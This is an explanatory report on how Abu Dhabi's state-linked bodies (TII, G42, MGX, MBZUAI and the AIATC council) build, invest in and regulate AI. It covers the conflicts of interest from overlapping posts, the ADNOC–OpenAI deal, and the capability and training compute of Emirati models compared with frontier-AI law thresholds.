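# The UAE as AI developer, investor and regulator

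## What are TII, G42 and MGX, and how is the UAE governed?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the southern shore of the Persian Gulf. Most of its advanced AI work happens in Abu Dhabi, its capital and largest emirate. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute, builds the Falcon family of language models. G42, a technology group whose chairman belongs to the ruling family, runs data centres and also builds models. MGX, an investment company, buys stakes in American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Abu Dhabi makes its AI policy through the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), whose members include some of the companies' leaders. Whether anyone can examine these bodies independently depends on who owns them and how the UAE is governed.

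### Seven rulers and one federation

Each of the seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah) has a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority under the 1971 constitution (available in English as Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*). Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council* (2026) gives the same rule and adds that the council's deliberations are confidential. Abu Dhabi can therefore veto any substantive federal decision in private.

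The Supreme Council can elect any of its seven members as president for a renewable five-year term. In practice, according to the Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries*, the president is always the ruler of Abu Dhabi and the prime minister is always the ruler of Dubai. The prime minister leads the federal Cabinet, which drafts federal laws and runs the federal ministries. Ministers answer to the president and the Supreme Council, and both can remove a prime minister.

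The Federal National Council, a parliament with limited powers, has forty members. The rulers appoint half of them and select the electoral college that votes for the other half. The council meets in public, and ministers have to answer its questions. It can amend or reject a bill, but the president may enact the bill anyway once the Supreme Council has approved it. The Cabinet can stop a debate by declaring the subject contrary to the country's highest interests. Even an Abu Dhabi government agency, the Executive Affairs Authority, calls the Federal National Council "consultative" in *Government in the United Arab Emirates*. Fanack's *Politics of UAE*, an outside assessment, goes further and finds no genuinely representative political institutions at either the federal or the emirate level. The preamble to the constitution names "a full-fledged representative democratic regime" as the goal,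 but more than fifty years later the rulers still hold the deciding votes.

The courts have somewhat more protection. The constitution declares judges independent and bars the president from dismissing a Federal Supreme Court judge at will. But the president appoints those judges with the Supreme Council's approval, and judges on fixed contracts leave when their contracts end. Ordinary citizens also cannot directly challenge a law as unconstitutional. Only an emirate, a federal authority or another court already hearing a related case can bring the challenge.

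The split between federal and emirate powers matters most for AI. The constitution lists the subjects that belong to the federation, including defence, telecommunications, education, company law and intellectual property. Everything else stays with the emirates, although federal law prevails where the two conflict. The constitution dates from 1971 and does not list AI. Both levels of government now have bodies for it. Abu Dhabi has AIATC, and the UAE approved a federal AI and Data Authority in June 2026.

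Under Article 23 of the constitution, natural resources are the public property of the emirate where they lie, and most of the country's oil lies in Abu Dhabi. The funds that invest this wealth belong to Abu Dhabi, not the federation, as do TII and its parent body. The federal government is a weaker outside check on these entities than Washington would be on a company owned by an American state, because the president of the UAE is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, currently Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. For example, Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed was president when TII's parent was created, but he issued the law creating it as ruler of Abu Dhabi.

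### Who owns the builders and the funds

That parent is the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). According to ASPIRE's *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law establishing Advanced Technology Research*, Law No. 14 of 2020 made ATRC a separate legal entity attached to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints ATRC's board. Under the law, ATRC proposes research policy for the emirate and sets the standards for approving and funding research contracts, subject to the Executive Council's approval. It also awards grants and may found or invest in companies. STS forum lists three arms of ATRC: ASPIRE manages research programmes, TII does applied research, and VentureOne turns the results into businesses.

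TII started work in 2020, and its board first met in August of that year. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches a centre for advanced technology research* lists its first seven fields, which ranged from quantum research and cryptography to directed energy (which includes laser weapons) but did not include AI. The Falcon models came later, from 2023, and their licences contain the clearest public statement of TII's legal form. In them, TII (2024) gives its full name as "Technology Innovation Institute – Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", meaning a limited liability company with a single owner. The licences do not name the owner, but because TII is part of ATRC, the owner is presumably ATRC itself or another part of the Abu Dhabi government. "State-owned" seems a fair description in either case.

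The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is the other public institution that builds models. Abu Dhabi announced it in 2019 as a graduate university devoted to AI and named it after the present ruler. It is a state foundation with no shareholders. Its researchers worked with Inception, a G42 subsidiary, and the American chip company Cerebras on Jais, an Arabic-English language model released in August 2023. This collaboration limits how far MBZUAI could serve as an outside examiner of G42, although universities usually have more freedom to criticise than companies do.

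Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, which means it invests a state's money. It began in 2002 and took its present form, Mubadala Investment Company, in a merger in 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Mubadala Investment Company* describes it as "established and owned by the Abu Dhabi Government". It invests far beyond AI, but it is a shareholder in G42 and a founding partner of MGX.

G42 is harder to classify. Founded in 2018 and registered as Group 42 Holding Ltd, it is legally a private company, with subsidiaries in data centres, cloud computing, health care, satellites and language models. Mubadala took a stake in 2020 and handed over two technology businesses as part of the deal. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, invested about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*,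 which covers the company's year-end meeting in 2025, still describes Microsoft as a minority shareholder. Some accounts name the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, as the controlling shareholder. G42 does not publish a full breakdown of its ownership, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the company belongs to the government, to members of the ruling family as private individuals, or to foreign investors.

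G42 is better described as "state-linked" than "state-owned", because no public evidence shows that the government holds a majority, but calling it simply private would be worse. "State-linked" here covers any body that the state or its ruling families own, fund, chair or direct, whatever its legal form. When Silver Lake invested in G42 in 2021, it listed the other directors, who included the head of Mubadala and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. Both men were still on the board at the end of 2025. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view after a group of American policy scholars visited the country in late 2024. It found that the government undoubtedly sees G42 as a "national champion" and described the company's leaders and the government as deeply interwoven.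 The UAE embassy had suggested some of the group's meetings, which is a reason for caution about the reassuring parts of the report. There is little reason to doubt this finding, though, since Emirati officials had no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

MGX was the last of the three to be set up, in March 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush into AI and Abu Dhabi decided it needed a dedicated fund. Mubadala and G42 were the founding partners. Sharma reported in *Abu Dhabi sets up technology investment company MGX amid AI push* that the announcement came from AIATC, the policy council, which the president had created two months earlier. The council's remit covers policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, so it had the authority to launch an investment company. A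 body with responsibility for AI rules in Abu Dhabi therefore helped create one of the world's larger AI investors.

The National (2026) calls MGX a "private investment firm", which is accurate about its form but not very informative about its owners. The register of ADGM (Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone in the city) lists MGX Fund Management Limited as the manager of MGX Fund I, a limited partnership that dates from May 2024. Investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe have put money into the fund, but that does not ordinarily make them owners of its manager.

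The most specific account of who owns the manager comes from a poor source. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on an anonymous and conspiratorial website, summarises a disclosure form that MGX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2025. According to the summary, Mubadala and G42 each hold between 50 and 75 per cent of MGX's holding company through chains of subsidiaries. Two owners can't both have more than half, so if the summary is right, each has exactly 50 per cent. MGX also reportedly asked the regulator to keep further ownership details confidential. An even split would fit what the founding partners have said in public, but it needs to be checked against the form. If it is correct, the Abu Dhabi government owns at least half of MGX through Mubadala, and the other half belongs to G42, which does not publish a list of its shareholders.

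### Developer, investor, regulator

These bodies fill three roles that many countries try to keep separate: developer, investor and regulator. TII, G42 and MBZUAI build AI models and decide when to release them. MGX and Mubadala invest in companies and gain when those companies grow. A regulator sets the rules that developers must follow, or decides that there will be none. AIATC does part of this work for Abu Dhabi, and the federal Cabinet does it for the whole country.

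ATRC comes close to holding all three roles by itself. It is the parent of a developer and may invest in companies. Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference that profiles the council, also credits it with "driving policy and regulation". That regulatory role is easy to overstate, because the standards mentioned in the 2020 law concern which research contracts to approve and fund, not the safety of AI models. Still, ATRC's mandate gives it an obvious say in what rules its own subsidiary should face.

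A conflict of interest arises when a person has a duty to judge something fairly but stands to gain from a particular answer. If tests suggest that a new model could help someone break into computer networks, a regulator should ask whether to delay its release. Each month of delay loses the developer customers, and may lower the value of the investor's shares. Three different people in these roles would argue, and probably leave a record of it, whereas one person holding all three would weigh the interests privately. An official who owns a developer could also write rules that mostly burden its competitors. A conflict of interest is not evidence that anyone has behaved badly, but it means that other people cannot simply trust the decision.

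Emirati officials and researchers tend to present the overlap as a strength. In *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, describes a "whole-of-government approach" in which research, regulation and deployment reinforce one another. The claim has some merit, since regulators who work beside engineers may understand the technology sooner, and a unified government can act quickly. But this argument for coordination leaves open who would notice if a coordinated decision were wrong.

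Article 62 of the UAE constitution bars the prime minister, his deputies and federal ministers from any professional, commercial or financial activity while in office. Article 63 forbids them to exploit their posts for their own benefit or that of people close to them. Neither article covers the officials of individual emirates, and most of the AI bodies belong to an emirate.

### Four tests of independent scrutiny

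"Oversight" can mean anything from a friendly advisory board to a criminal investigation. Four questions make it possible to compare very different kinds of examiner:

1. Independence: can the leaders of the body under examination appoint, direct or dismiss the examiner? If they can, the examiner fails this test, however honest the individuals may be.
2. Access: what can the examiner see? Testing a finished model is one level of access. Training data, internal safety tests and board papers are another.
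3. Power: can the examiner compel a change, for instance by stopping a release or imposing a fine?
4. Publication: do the findings reach the public, including the unwelcome ones?

Most real examiners pass some of these tests and fail others, and access in particular comes in degrees. For example, under TII's licence for Falcon 2 11B, a 2024 model, anyone may download and study the trained model. But the licence describes the initial release as "in Object form only", and it counts the training datasets as part of the source form, which that release excludes. An outside researcher could learn a great deal about how the model behaves but much less about why it behaves that way.

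An invented case shows how the four tests work together. A city owns a company that builds an AI system to decide which hospital patients doctors see first, and the mayor chairs the company. The city's health inspector can read every internal record and switch the system off, but the mayor appoints the inspector, and the inspector's reports stay in the mayor's office. A university abroad downloads the system, finds that it ranks elderly patients too low and publishes the result. The university is independent, but it has never seen the company's records and cannot make the city change anything. Together the inspector and the university pass all four tests, but neither does so alone. The inspector could fix the fault but works for the mayor, who has the most reason to play it down, and the university depends on the mayor to act on its findings.

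## Who holds posts in more than one of these bodies?

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed holds more of the important posts in Abu Dhabi's AI sector than anyone else. He chairs AIATC, G42 and MGX. He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. Three other members of AIATC, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao, hold senior posts at both G42 and MGX. These four men can help set a policy, run a company that has to follow it and invest in other companies that it affects.

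### The eleven members of AIATC

The president appoints AIATC's members as ruler of Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* names the six people he chose in January 2024. He first changed the membership on 12 February 2025, when he added three people, according to *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), a note from the American law firm Akin. He added two more on 23 October 2025, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. The membership seems to have stayed the same since then, as Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الذكاء الاصطناعي والتكنولوجيا المتقدمة* (2026), an Arabic report from the state news agency, lists the same eleven people at a meeting on 6 October 2026.

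The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the October 2025 line-up without giving the members' other jobs. Most of the table below relies on Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025), which listed those jobs at the time. Such posts change. For example, Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* listed Al Zaabi as vice-chair of the central bank in January 2024, but the 2025 list does not mention that post. The table therefore gives the latest date for which a source confirms each post. A dash means none of these sources lists a post.

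| Member | Role on AIATC | G42 | MGX | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chair, since January 2024 | Chair (end of 2025) | Chair (2026) | Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi (October 2026); national security adviser (October 2025) |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Vice-chair, since January 2024 | – | – | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi; chair of the Executive Council (November 2026) |
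| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general; member since January 2024 | Director (end of 2025) | Vice-chair (October 2025) | Chief executive of Mubadala; chair of MBZUAI's trustees; chair of the Executive Affairs Authority (October 2025) |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member since January 2024 | Director (end of 2025) | Director (October 2025) | Chair of the Department of Finance; chair of the telecoms group e&; MBZUAI trustee (October 2025) |
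| Peng Xiao | Member since January 2024 | Chief executive (October 2025) | Director (October 2025) | – |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Member since January 2024 | – | – | Secretary general of ATRC; chair of the defence group EDGE (October 2025) |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | Member since February 2025 | – | – | Chair of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs; chair of the Abu Dhabi Executive Office (October 2025) |
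| Sultan Al Jaber | Member since February 2025 | – | – | Federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology; chief executive of the state oil company ADNOC (November 2026) |
| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | Member since February 2025 | – | – | Federal Minister of Investment; chief executive of the state holding company ADQ (October 2025) |
| Humaid Abushibs | Member since October 2025 | – | – | President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the state audit body (October 2025) |
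| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Member since October 2025 | – | – | Chair of the Department of Government Enablement; ATRC board member (October 2025) |

Most of these posts are credible because official bodies announce them and have no reason to invent them. The most recent source for Sheikh Tahnoon as chair of MGX, however, is a small trade site. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* (2026) reports that he led the company's second board meeting of 2026. A headline in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, shown beside its article *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025), supports this by reporting that he chaired MGX's first board meeting of 2025. Only Middle East AI News gives Abushibs a post at the audit body. The official lists give just his name, so his entry most needs a second source.

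The names also show family ties, since "bin" means "son of". Sheikh Tahnoon is the president's brother, and Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed is the president's son. Sheikh Khaled has no listed post at G42 or MGX, but as chair of the Executive Council he appoints the board of ATRC, the parent of the third builder, TII.

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs a company that builds AI models and is also the UAE's national security adviser, the official a government would ask about a model that could help hackers. He may well know more about the danger than an outsider would, but he also has more to lose if the model is delayed.

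### From six members to eleven

All of the council's six founding members except Sheikh Khaled already had a senior role at a body that builds or funds AI. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the council's announcement of MGX to 11 March 2024, when these six were the council's only members. Four of them now help to lead MGX.

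The five newcomers of 2025 mostly represent other parts of the state. Al Jaber runs the oil company, Al Suwaidi came from the holding company ADQ, and Al Mazrouei and Al Kuttab lead government offices. Middle East AI News suggests that the president enlarged the council to align it more closely with the government's technology plans, which include making Abu Dhabi the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. This seems plausible, but it is the outlet's guess.

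The additions reduced the four people who hold leadership posts at both G42 and MGX from a majority of the council to a minority. But Sheikh Tahnoon is still the chair, and all eleven members come from the government or state-linked companies.

Abushibs might look like an exception, because an auditor's job is to check other people's work. He could question costs before the government has spent the money. But he would be poorly placed to criticise a plan later if he had sat on the council that backed it. His authority's legal remit determines whether it can examine companies such as G42 at all.

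AIATC has more authority than the groups of executives that many governments invite to advise them on AI. Al Bayan describes it as the highest authority in Abu Dhabi for projects, investments and research in AI and advanced technology.

### Members review their own projects

AIATC publishes short accounts of its meetings. On 4 June 2025 it heard updates on projects at ADQ, ATRC and e&, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Al Suwaidi, who ran ADQ, Al Bannai, who ran ATRC, and Al Zaabi, who chaired e&, all attended. At the start of October 2025 the council looked at the government's digital strategy (Alomar, 2025, *Abu Dhabi reviews plans to become world's first AI-enabled government by 2027*). Members also received updates on AI projects, investments and research, according to the official account, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*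 (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025).

The agenda of 6 October 2026 was even closer to the members' other jobs. It included the UAE–US AI Campus, a large data centre site in Abu Dhabi. UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* names G42 as the builder and quotes Sheikh Tahnoon on the project as Deputy Ruler and chairman of AIATC. The council also discussed support for open-source models. TII and MBZUAI release models that others can download, and Al Bannai, Al Kuttab, Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi all have posts at one of those institutions or its parent. A third item was the plan for an AI-native government, which involves Al Kuttab's department.

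The council's meetings cannot provide an outside review, because the people who hear the updates lead many of the organisations concerned. This overlap can be read as harmless, since a council that coordinates projects has to hear from the people who run them, such as the head of ATRC when it discusses research.

The accounts of the June 2025 and October 2026 meetings list who attended and what they discussed, but contain no record of a vote, a disagreement or a member stepping out because of a conflict of interest, and no reference to safety or risk. These omissions are weak evidence about what happened in the meetings, because press notices tend to be brief and positive, but they leave the public unable to tell whether the council ever turns a project down.

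### One agreement, step by step

On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and OpenAI to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reports that the first use will be planning oil and gas fields. ADNOC says the system could cut the time needed to draw up a development plan from months to hours. Other agents will study supply, demand, prices and profit margins before the company extracts any crude oil. Human experts will oversee major decisions. The companies have not disclosed the price or the starting date.

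The buyer is ADNOC, which belongs to the state. Sultan Al Jaber runs it, serves as a federal minister and sits on AIATC.

G42 provides the computing and signed through a subsidiary, Inception42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs AIATC, the policy council on which the buyer's chief executive sits. Other members include G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi, who were on G42's board at the end of 2025.

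OpenAI provides the models, and MGX owns part of OpenAI. TRENDS MENA reported that MGX joined a multi-billion-dollar funding round that OpenAI completed in October 2024. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reported that MGX invested again in October 2025, buying shares from existing holders in a secondary sale. That sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. MGX co-led a $122 billion round in 2026, MENA Startup Digest reported. The valuation covers the whole company and the funding totals cover all investors, so these figures do not show the size of MGX's stake. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, so he has a leading position at one supplier and at a shareholder of the other.

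The two suppliers also work together elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42 as a partner in a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, and Stanciuc reports that G42 is building it. If ADNOC became unhappy with G42's service, OpenAI would have a reason not to get involved. Sheikh Khaled, the vice-chair of AIATC, watched the parties sign.

The overlap matters most for the price and for what happens when something goes wrong. A buyer normally wants to pay less, compare rival offers and complain about faults. If ADNOC paid G42 too much, any G42 shareholders other than the government would gain at the public's expense. In a hypothetical case where the government owned all of ADNOC and 40 per cent of G42, an overpayment of $10 million would give the other shareholders $6 million. If the government owned all of both companies, the overpayment would only move money within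 the state. Outsiders cannot calculate the real amount because neither G42's full ownership nor the price is public.

MGX's stake in OpenAI is a weaker motive for favouring this particular contract. Even a contract worth several hundred million dollars would hardly change the value of a company that investors priced at $500 billion, and MGX would get only a fraction of any gain. The stake is better evidence of a long-term relationship than of a motive.

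The posts show that the same small group has authority on several sides of the agreement, but not that anyone used it improperly. ADNOC may have compared several suppliers and chosen the best. Al Jaber may have bargained hard, since he is responsible for a large company himself. It is unclear whether AIATC discussed the contract, because the account of its meeting four weeks earlier mentions neither ADNOC nor OpenAI. Tender documents, minutes and a rule on when members must step aside would help to establish whether anyone acted improperly.

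### The state as customer

ADNOC's agreement was one of four that Abu Dhabi organisations signed with OpenAI that day. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, describes all four.

The Department of Government Enablement, which Al Kuttab chairs, leads the Machine-Readable Government project. Its staff convert selected rules into a format that AI systems can process. The systems then help officials check whether applications for permits or certificates meet the rules. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot on food imports is already running. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. These are sensible safeguards, though the description comes from the government that runs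 the project.

Mubadala, which Al Mubarak leads, signed with Inception42 and OpenAI to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. Mubadala is therefore a customer of both G42 and OpenAI. It owns shares in G42, and MGX, which it founded with G42, owns shares in OpenAI.

Three of the four agreements each have a customer whose leader sits on AIATC. Under the fourth, which has no single buyer, Inception42 and OpenAI will jointly promote OpenAI's models to government bodies, businesses and schools across the UAE for five years.

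mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025) lists Sheikh Tahnoon, Sheikh Khaled, Al Mazrouei and Al Kuttab among those present when the president met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September 2025. MGX bought shares in OpenAI the next month, and Al Kuttab's department signed its agreement with the company about a year later. The order of events does not prove that the meeting led to either, but the list of attendees shows how few people are involved when Abu Dhabi deals with OpenAI as a government, an investor and a customer.

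A large customer can usefully examine an AI system. By the four tests of independent scrutiny, ADNOC should do well on access, because it will see how the agents perform on its own industrial data. It also has some power, since it can refuse to expand the system or renew the contract. It does less well on independence, because its chief executive and G42's chairman make policy together. It may do worst on publication, because companies seldom announce that a system they bought has failed, and doing so here would embarrass a supplier that the government regards as a national champion.

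### The federal AI minister answers to someone else

The UAE has had a Minister of State for AI since 2017, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition Reality* (2026). The post belongs to the federal Cabinet, under the ruler of Dubai as prime minister, and does not necessarily include oversight of the bodies in the table. The ruler of Abu Dhabi appoints AIATC's eleven members, none of whom is listed as the AI minister.

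The federal government also has a separate AI council. Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026) describes a session on 13 May 2026 that reviewed how ready federal ministries were to adopt AI agents. The council's chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, is a vice president of the UAE and another of the president's brothers. The session covered the federal government's own use of AI, and there is no sign that the council was examining G42, TII or MGX.

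Al Jaber and Al Suwaidi link the two levels, because both appear on AIATC's list as federal ministers. Article 62 of the constitution bars federal ministers from commercial activity while in office, but Al Jaber runs an oil company, and Al Suwaidi was running ADQ in October 2025. The government presumably regards running a state company as public service, not private business. If so, the article does little to separate ministers from state companies that buy or invest in AI.

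## How capable are Emirati AI models, and do frontier-AI laws reach them?

Emirati AI models are well behind the best American ones, and the strictest frontier-AI rules in the EU, California and New York almost certainly do not apply to them. Those rules start at a set amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon family, released in September 2026, is probably the strongest in the country. Its most compute-heavy model used between 40 and 70 per cent of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Some lighter EU duties do apply, but most legal control over these models rests with the UAE, where several of the developers' leaders also make AI policy.

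### Falcon, K2 and Jais

A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All three Emirati model families are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights and other people can run the models on their own computers.

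TII's Falcon came first. Falcon 180B, from September 2023, has 180 billion parameters, which made it one of the largest open-weight models at the time. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web pages. TII has built smaller models since. The largest Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters. On 7 October 2026 TII launched three more models, Al Bayan reported. The main one, Falcon-Emirati, has only 7 billion parameters, and Aletihad describes it as a model for the Emirati dialect and its cultural context. TII seems to have stopped competing on size and moved towards languages and uses that larger developers neglect.

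TII writes its own licences for Falcon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls them permissive and royalty-free. That is broadly right, although the Falcon 180B licence requires separate permission to offer the model to others as an online service.

MBZUAI's K2 family is now the most ambitious of the three. (It is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.) The university's Institute of Foundation Models, which dates from May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, released six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026. They range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The institute's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives unusually full training figures. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the other five on about 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the training text were synthetic, meaning written by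 AI models. The models carry the standard Apache 2.0 software licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

The 375-billion-parameter model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family is "dense", meaning every token passes through all of it.

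K2 Think is a related line of reasoning models. For the first version, in September 2025, MBZUAI fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. *K2-Think* (2025) explains that the team chose Qwen2.5-32B because it had no special training in reasoning, so any improvement would show whether their own method worked. That is a good scientific reason, but the choice also made the UAE's best-known reasoning model dependent on Chinese pre-training. MBZUAI released K2 Think under the Apache 2.0 licence, and in January 2026 it built a second version on its own base model, K2-V2.

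G42 built the first version of Jais with MBZUAI and Cerebras, though people often call it G42's model. *Jais 2* (2026) lists the same partners, who trained its two models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from scratch. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the team built each of the newest generation's six models by taking the finished K2 Horizon model of the same size and training it further on Arabic. Natural Arabic text made up only about 19 per cent of the first and largest stage of this extra training, because there is not enough of it. Translated and synthetic Arabic, including Arabic in Latin letters, made up about 38 per cent. The developers have published the weights of all six models, but only samples of the training data.

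The three names therefore cover two separate lines of models, TII's and MBZUAI's. A hidden flaw in K2 Horizon could pass into Jais 3, and outsiders who study one model will learn a lot about the other.

### How far behind the leaders?

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, combines several test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B scored 47 on the day of its release, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The same page gives Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 62 the day before, and two of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher. K2 Horizon was more than 15 points behind the best public models.

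K2 Horizon 375B was also behind some open-weight models. Willison (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. The Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters as K2 Horizon, though the two use a similar number for each token.

Later scores are easy to misread because Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index. It announced new versions on 4 and 7 September, just after the score of 47. *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, its Spanish page on the model, then gave a score of 31, against a median of 18 for comparable models. The score almost certainly fell because the tests had become harder. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best open-weight models available to download scored 32. Comparing K2 Horizon's 31 with that 32 does not show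 that it had caught up.

By MBZUAI's own figures, K2 Horizon 375B is weak on expert-level questions, scoring 32.0 on Humanity's Last Exam against 41.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. It is also weak on research-level physics problems, scoring 8.6 on CritPt against 22.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It does much better at practical work with software tools. On Toolathlon-Verified it scored 65.3, slightly above GPT-5.6 Terra and about six points below Claude Sonnet 5. It is also less likely than any of the three closed models in the comparison to make up an answer when it lacks the correct one.

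The choice of rivals makes K2 Horizon look a little stronger than it is, because Claude Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model in September 2026. *K2-Horizon* also describes its flagship as first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding tests, but it compares the flagship with only four others, which do not include Qwen 3.8 27B.

The gap seems smaller in Arabic. *Jais 3* reports that its largest model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 5 on Arabic tests, and that the extra training raised average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points over K2 Horizon, depending on the model's size. The team found faults in some common Arabic tests, including an answer key that gave NATO 15 members instead of 32. Three AI judges checked the questions, and the team dropped the 5.3 per cent that all three marked as flawed. It published the discarded questions so that others can check whether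 the cuts were fair.

None of these models is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. K2 Horizon stands out for its openness, and MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open family of models in history.

### How much compute did they take?

A simple rule gives a rough estimate of training compute. During training, each token passes forward through the model, which makes a prediction. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore:

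operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Falcon 180B, the rule gives 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. For a mixture of experts, only the parameters that each token uses count, so K2 Horizon 375B comes to 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table applies the rule to four models' pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from general text.

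| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 21% |
| K2 Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| K2 Horizon 36B (2026) | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 6% |

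MBZUAI trained its largest and most capable model with about half as much compute as its 32-billion-parameter model, and with less than TII used for Falcon 180B three years earlier.

The rule gives a low estimate for K2 Horizon 32B. Later training stages added more than 2 trillion tokens, which raises the estimate to about 4.7 × 10²⁴. The rule also leaves out the compute used for "attention", the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes little compute for short passages, but MBZUAI trained the model on passages of up to about half a million tokens. A generous allowance for attention, based on the published design, raises the estimate to nearly 7 × 10²⁴. AI models also wrote the synthetic text, and *K2-Horizon* gives no single figure for the compute this took. That figure would have to be very large to push the total past the EU threshold of 10²⁵,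 so the model is probably below the threshold, but not by a huge margin.

Jais 3 32B has used more compute than its K2 Horizon base because its developers trained it further. By the simple rule, it would have needed about 28 trillion extra tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than K2 Horizon 32B was trained on in total. An adaptation to one language is very unlikely to have used that many.

MBZUAI could cross the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations with its next model. Training a dense model of 80 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10²⁵.

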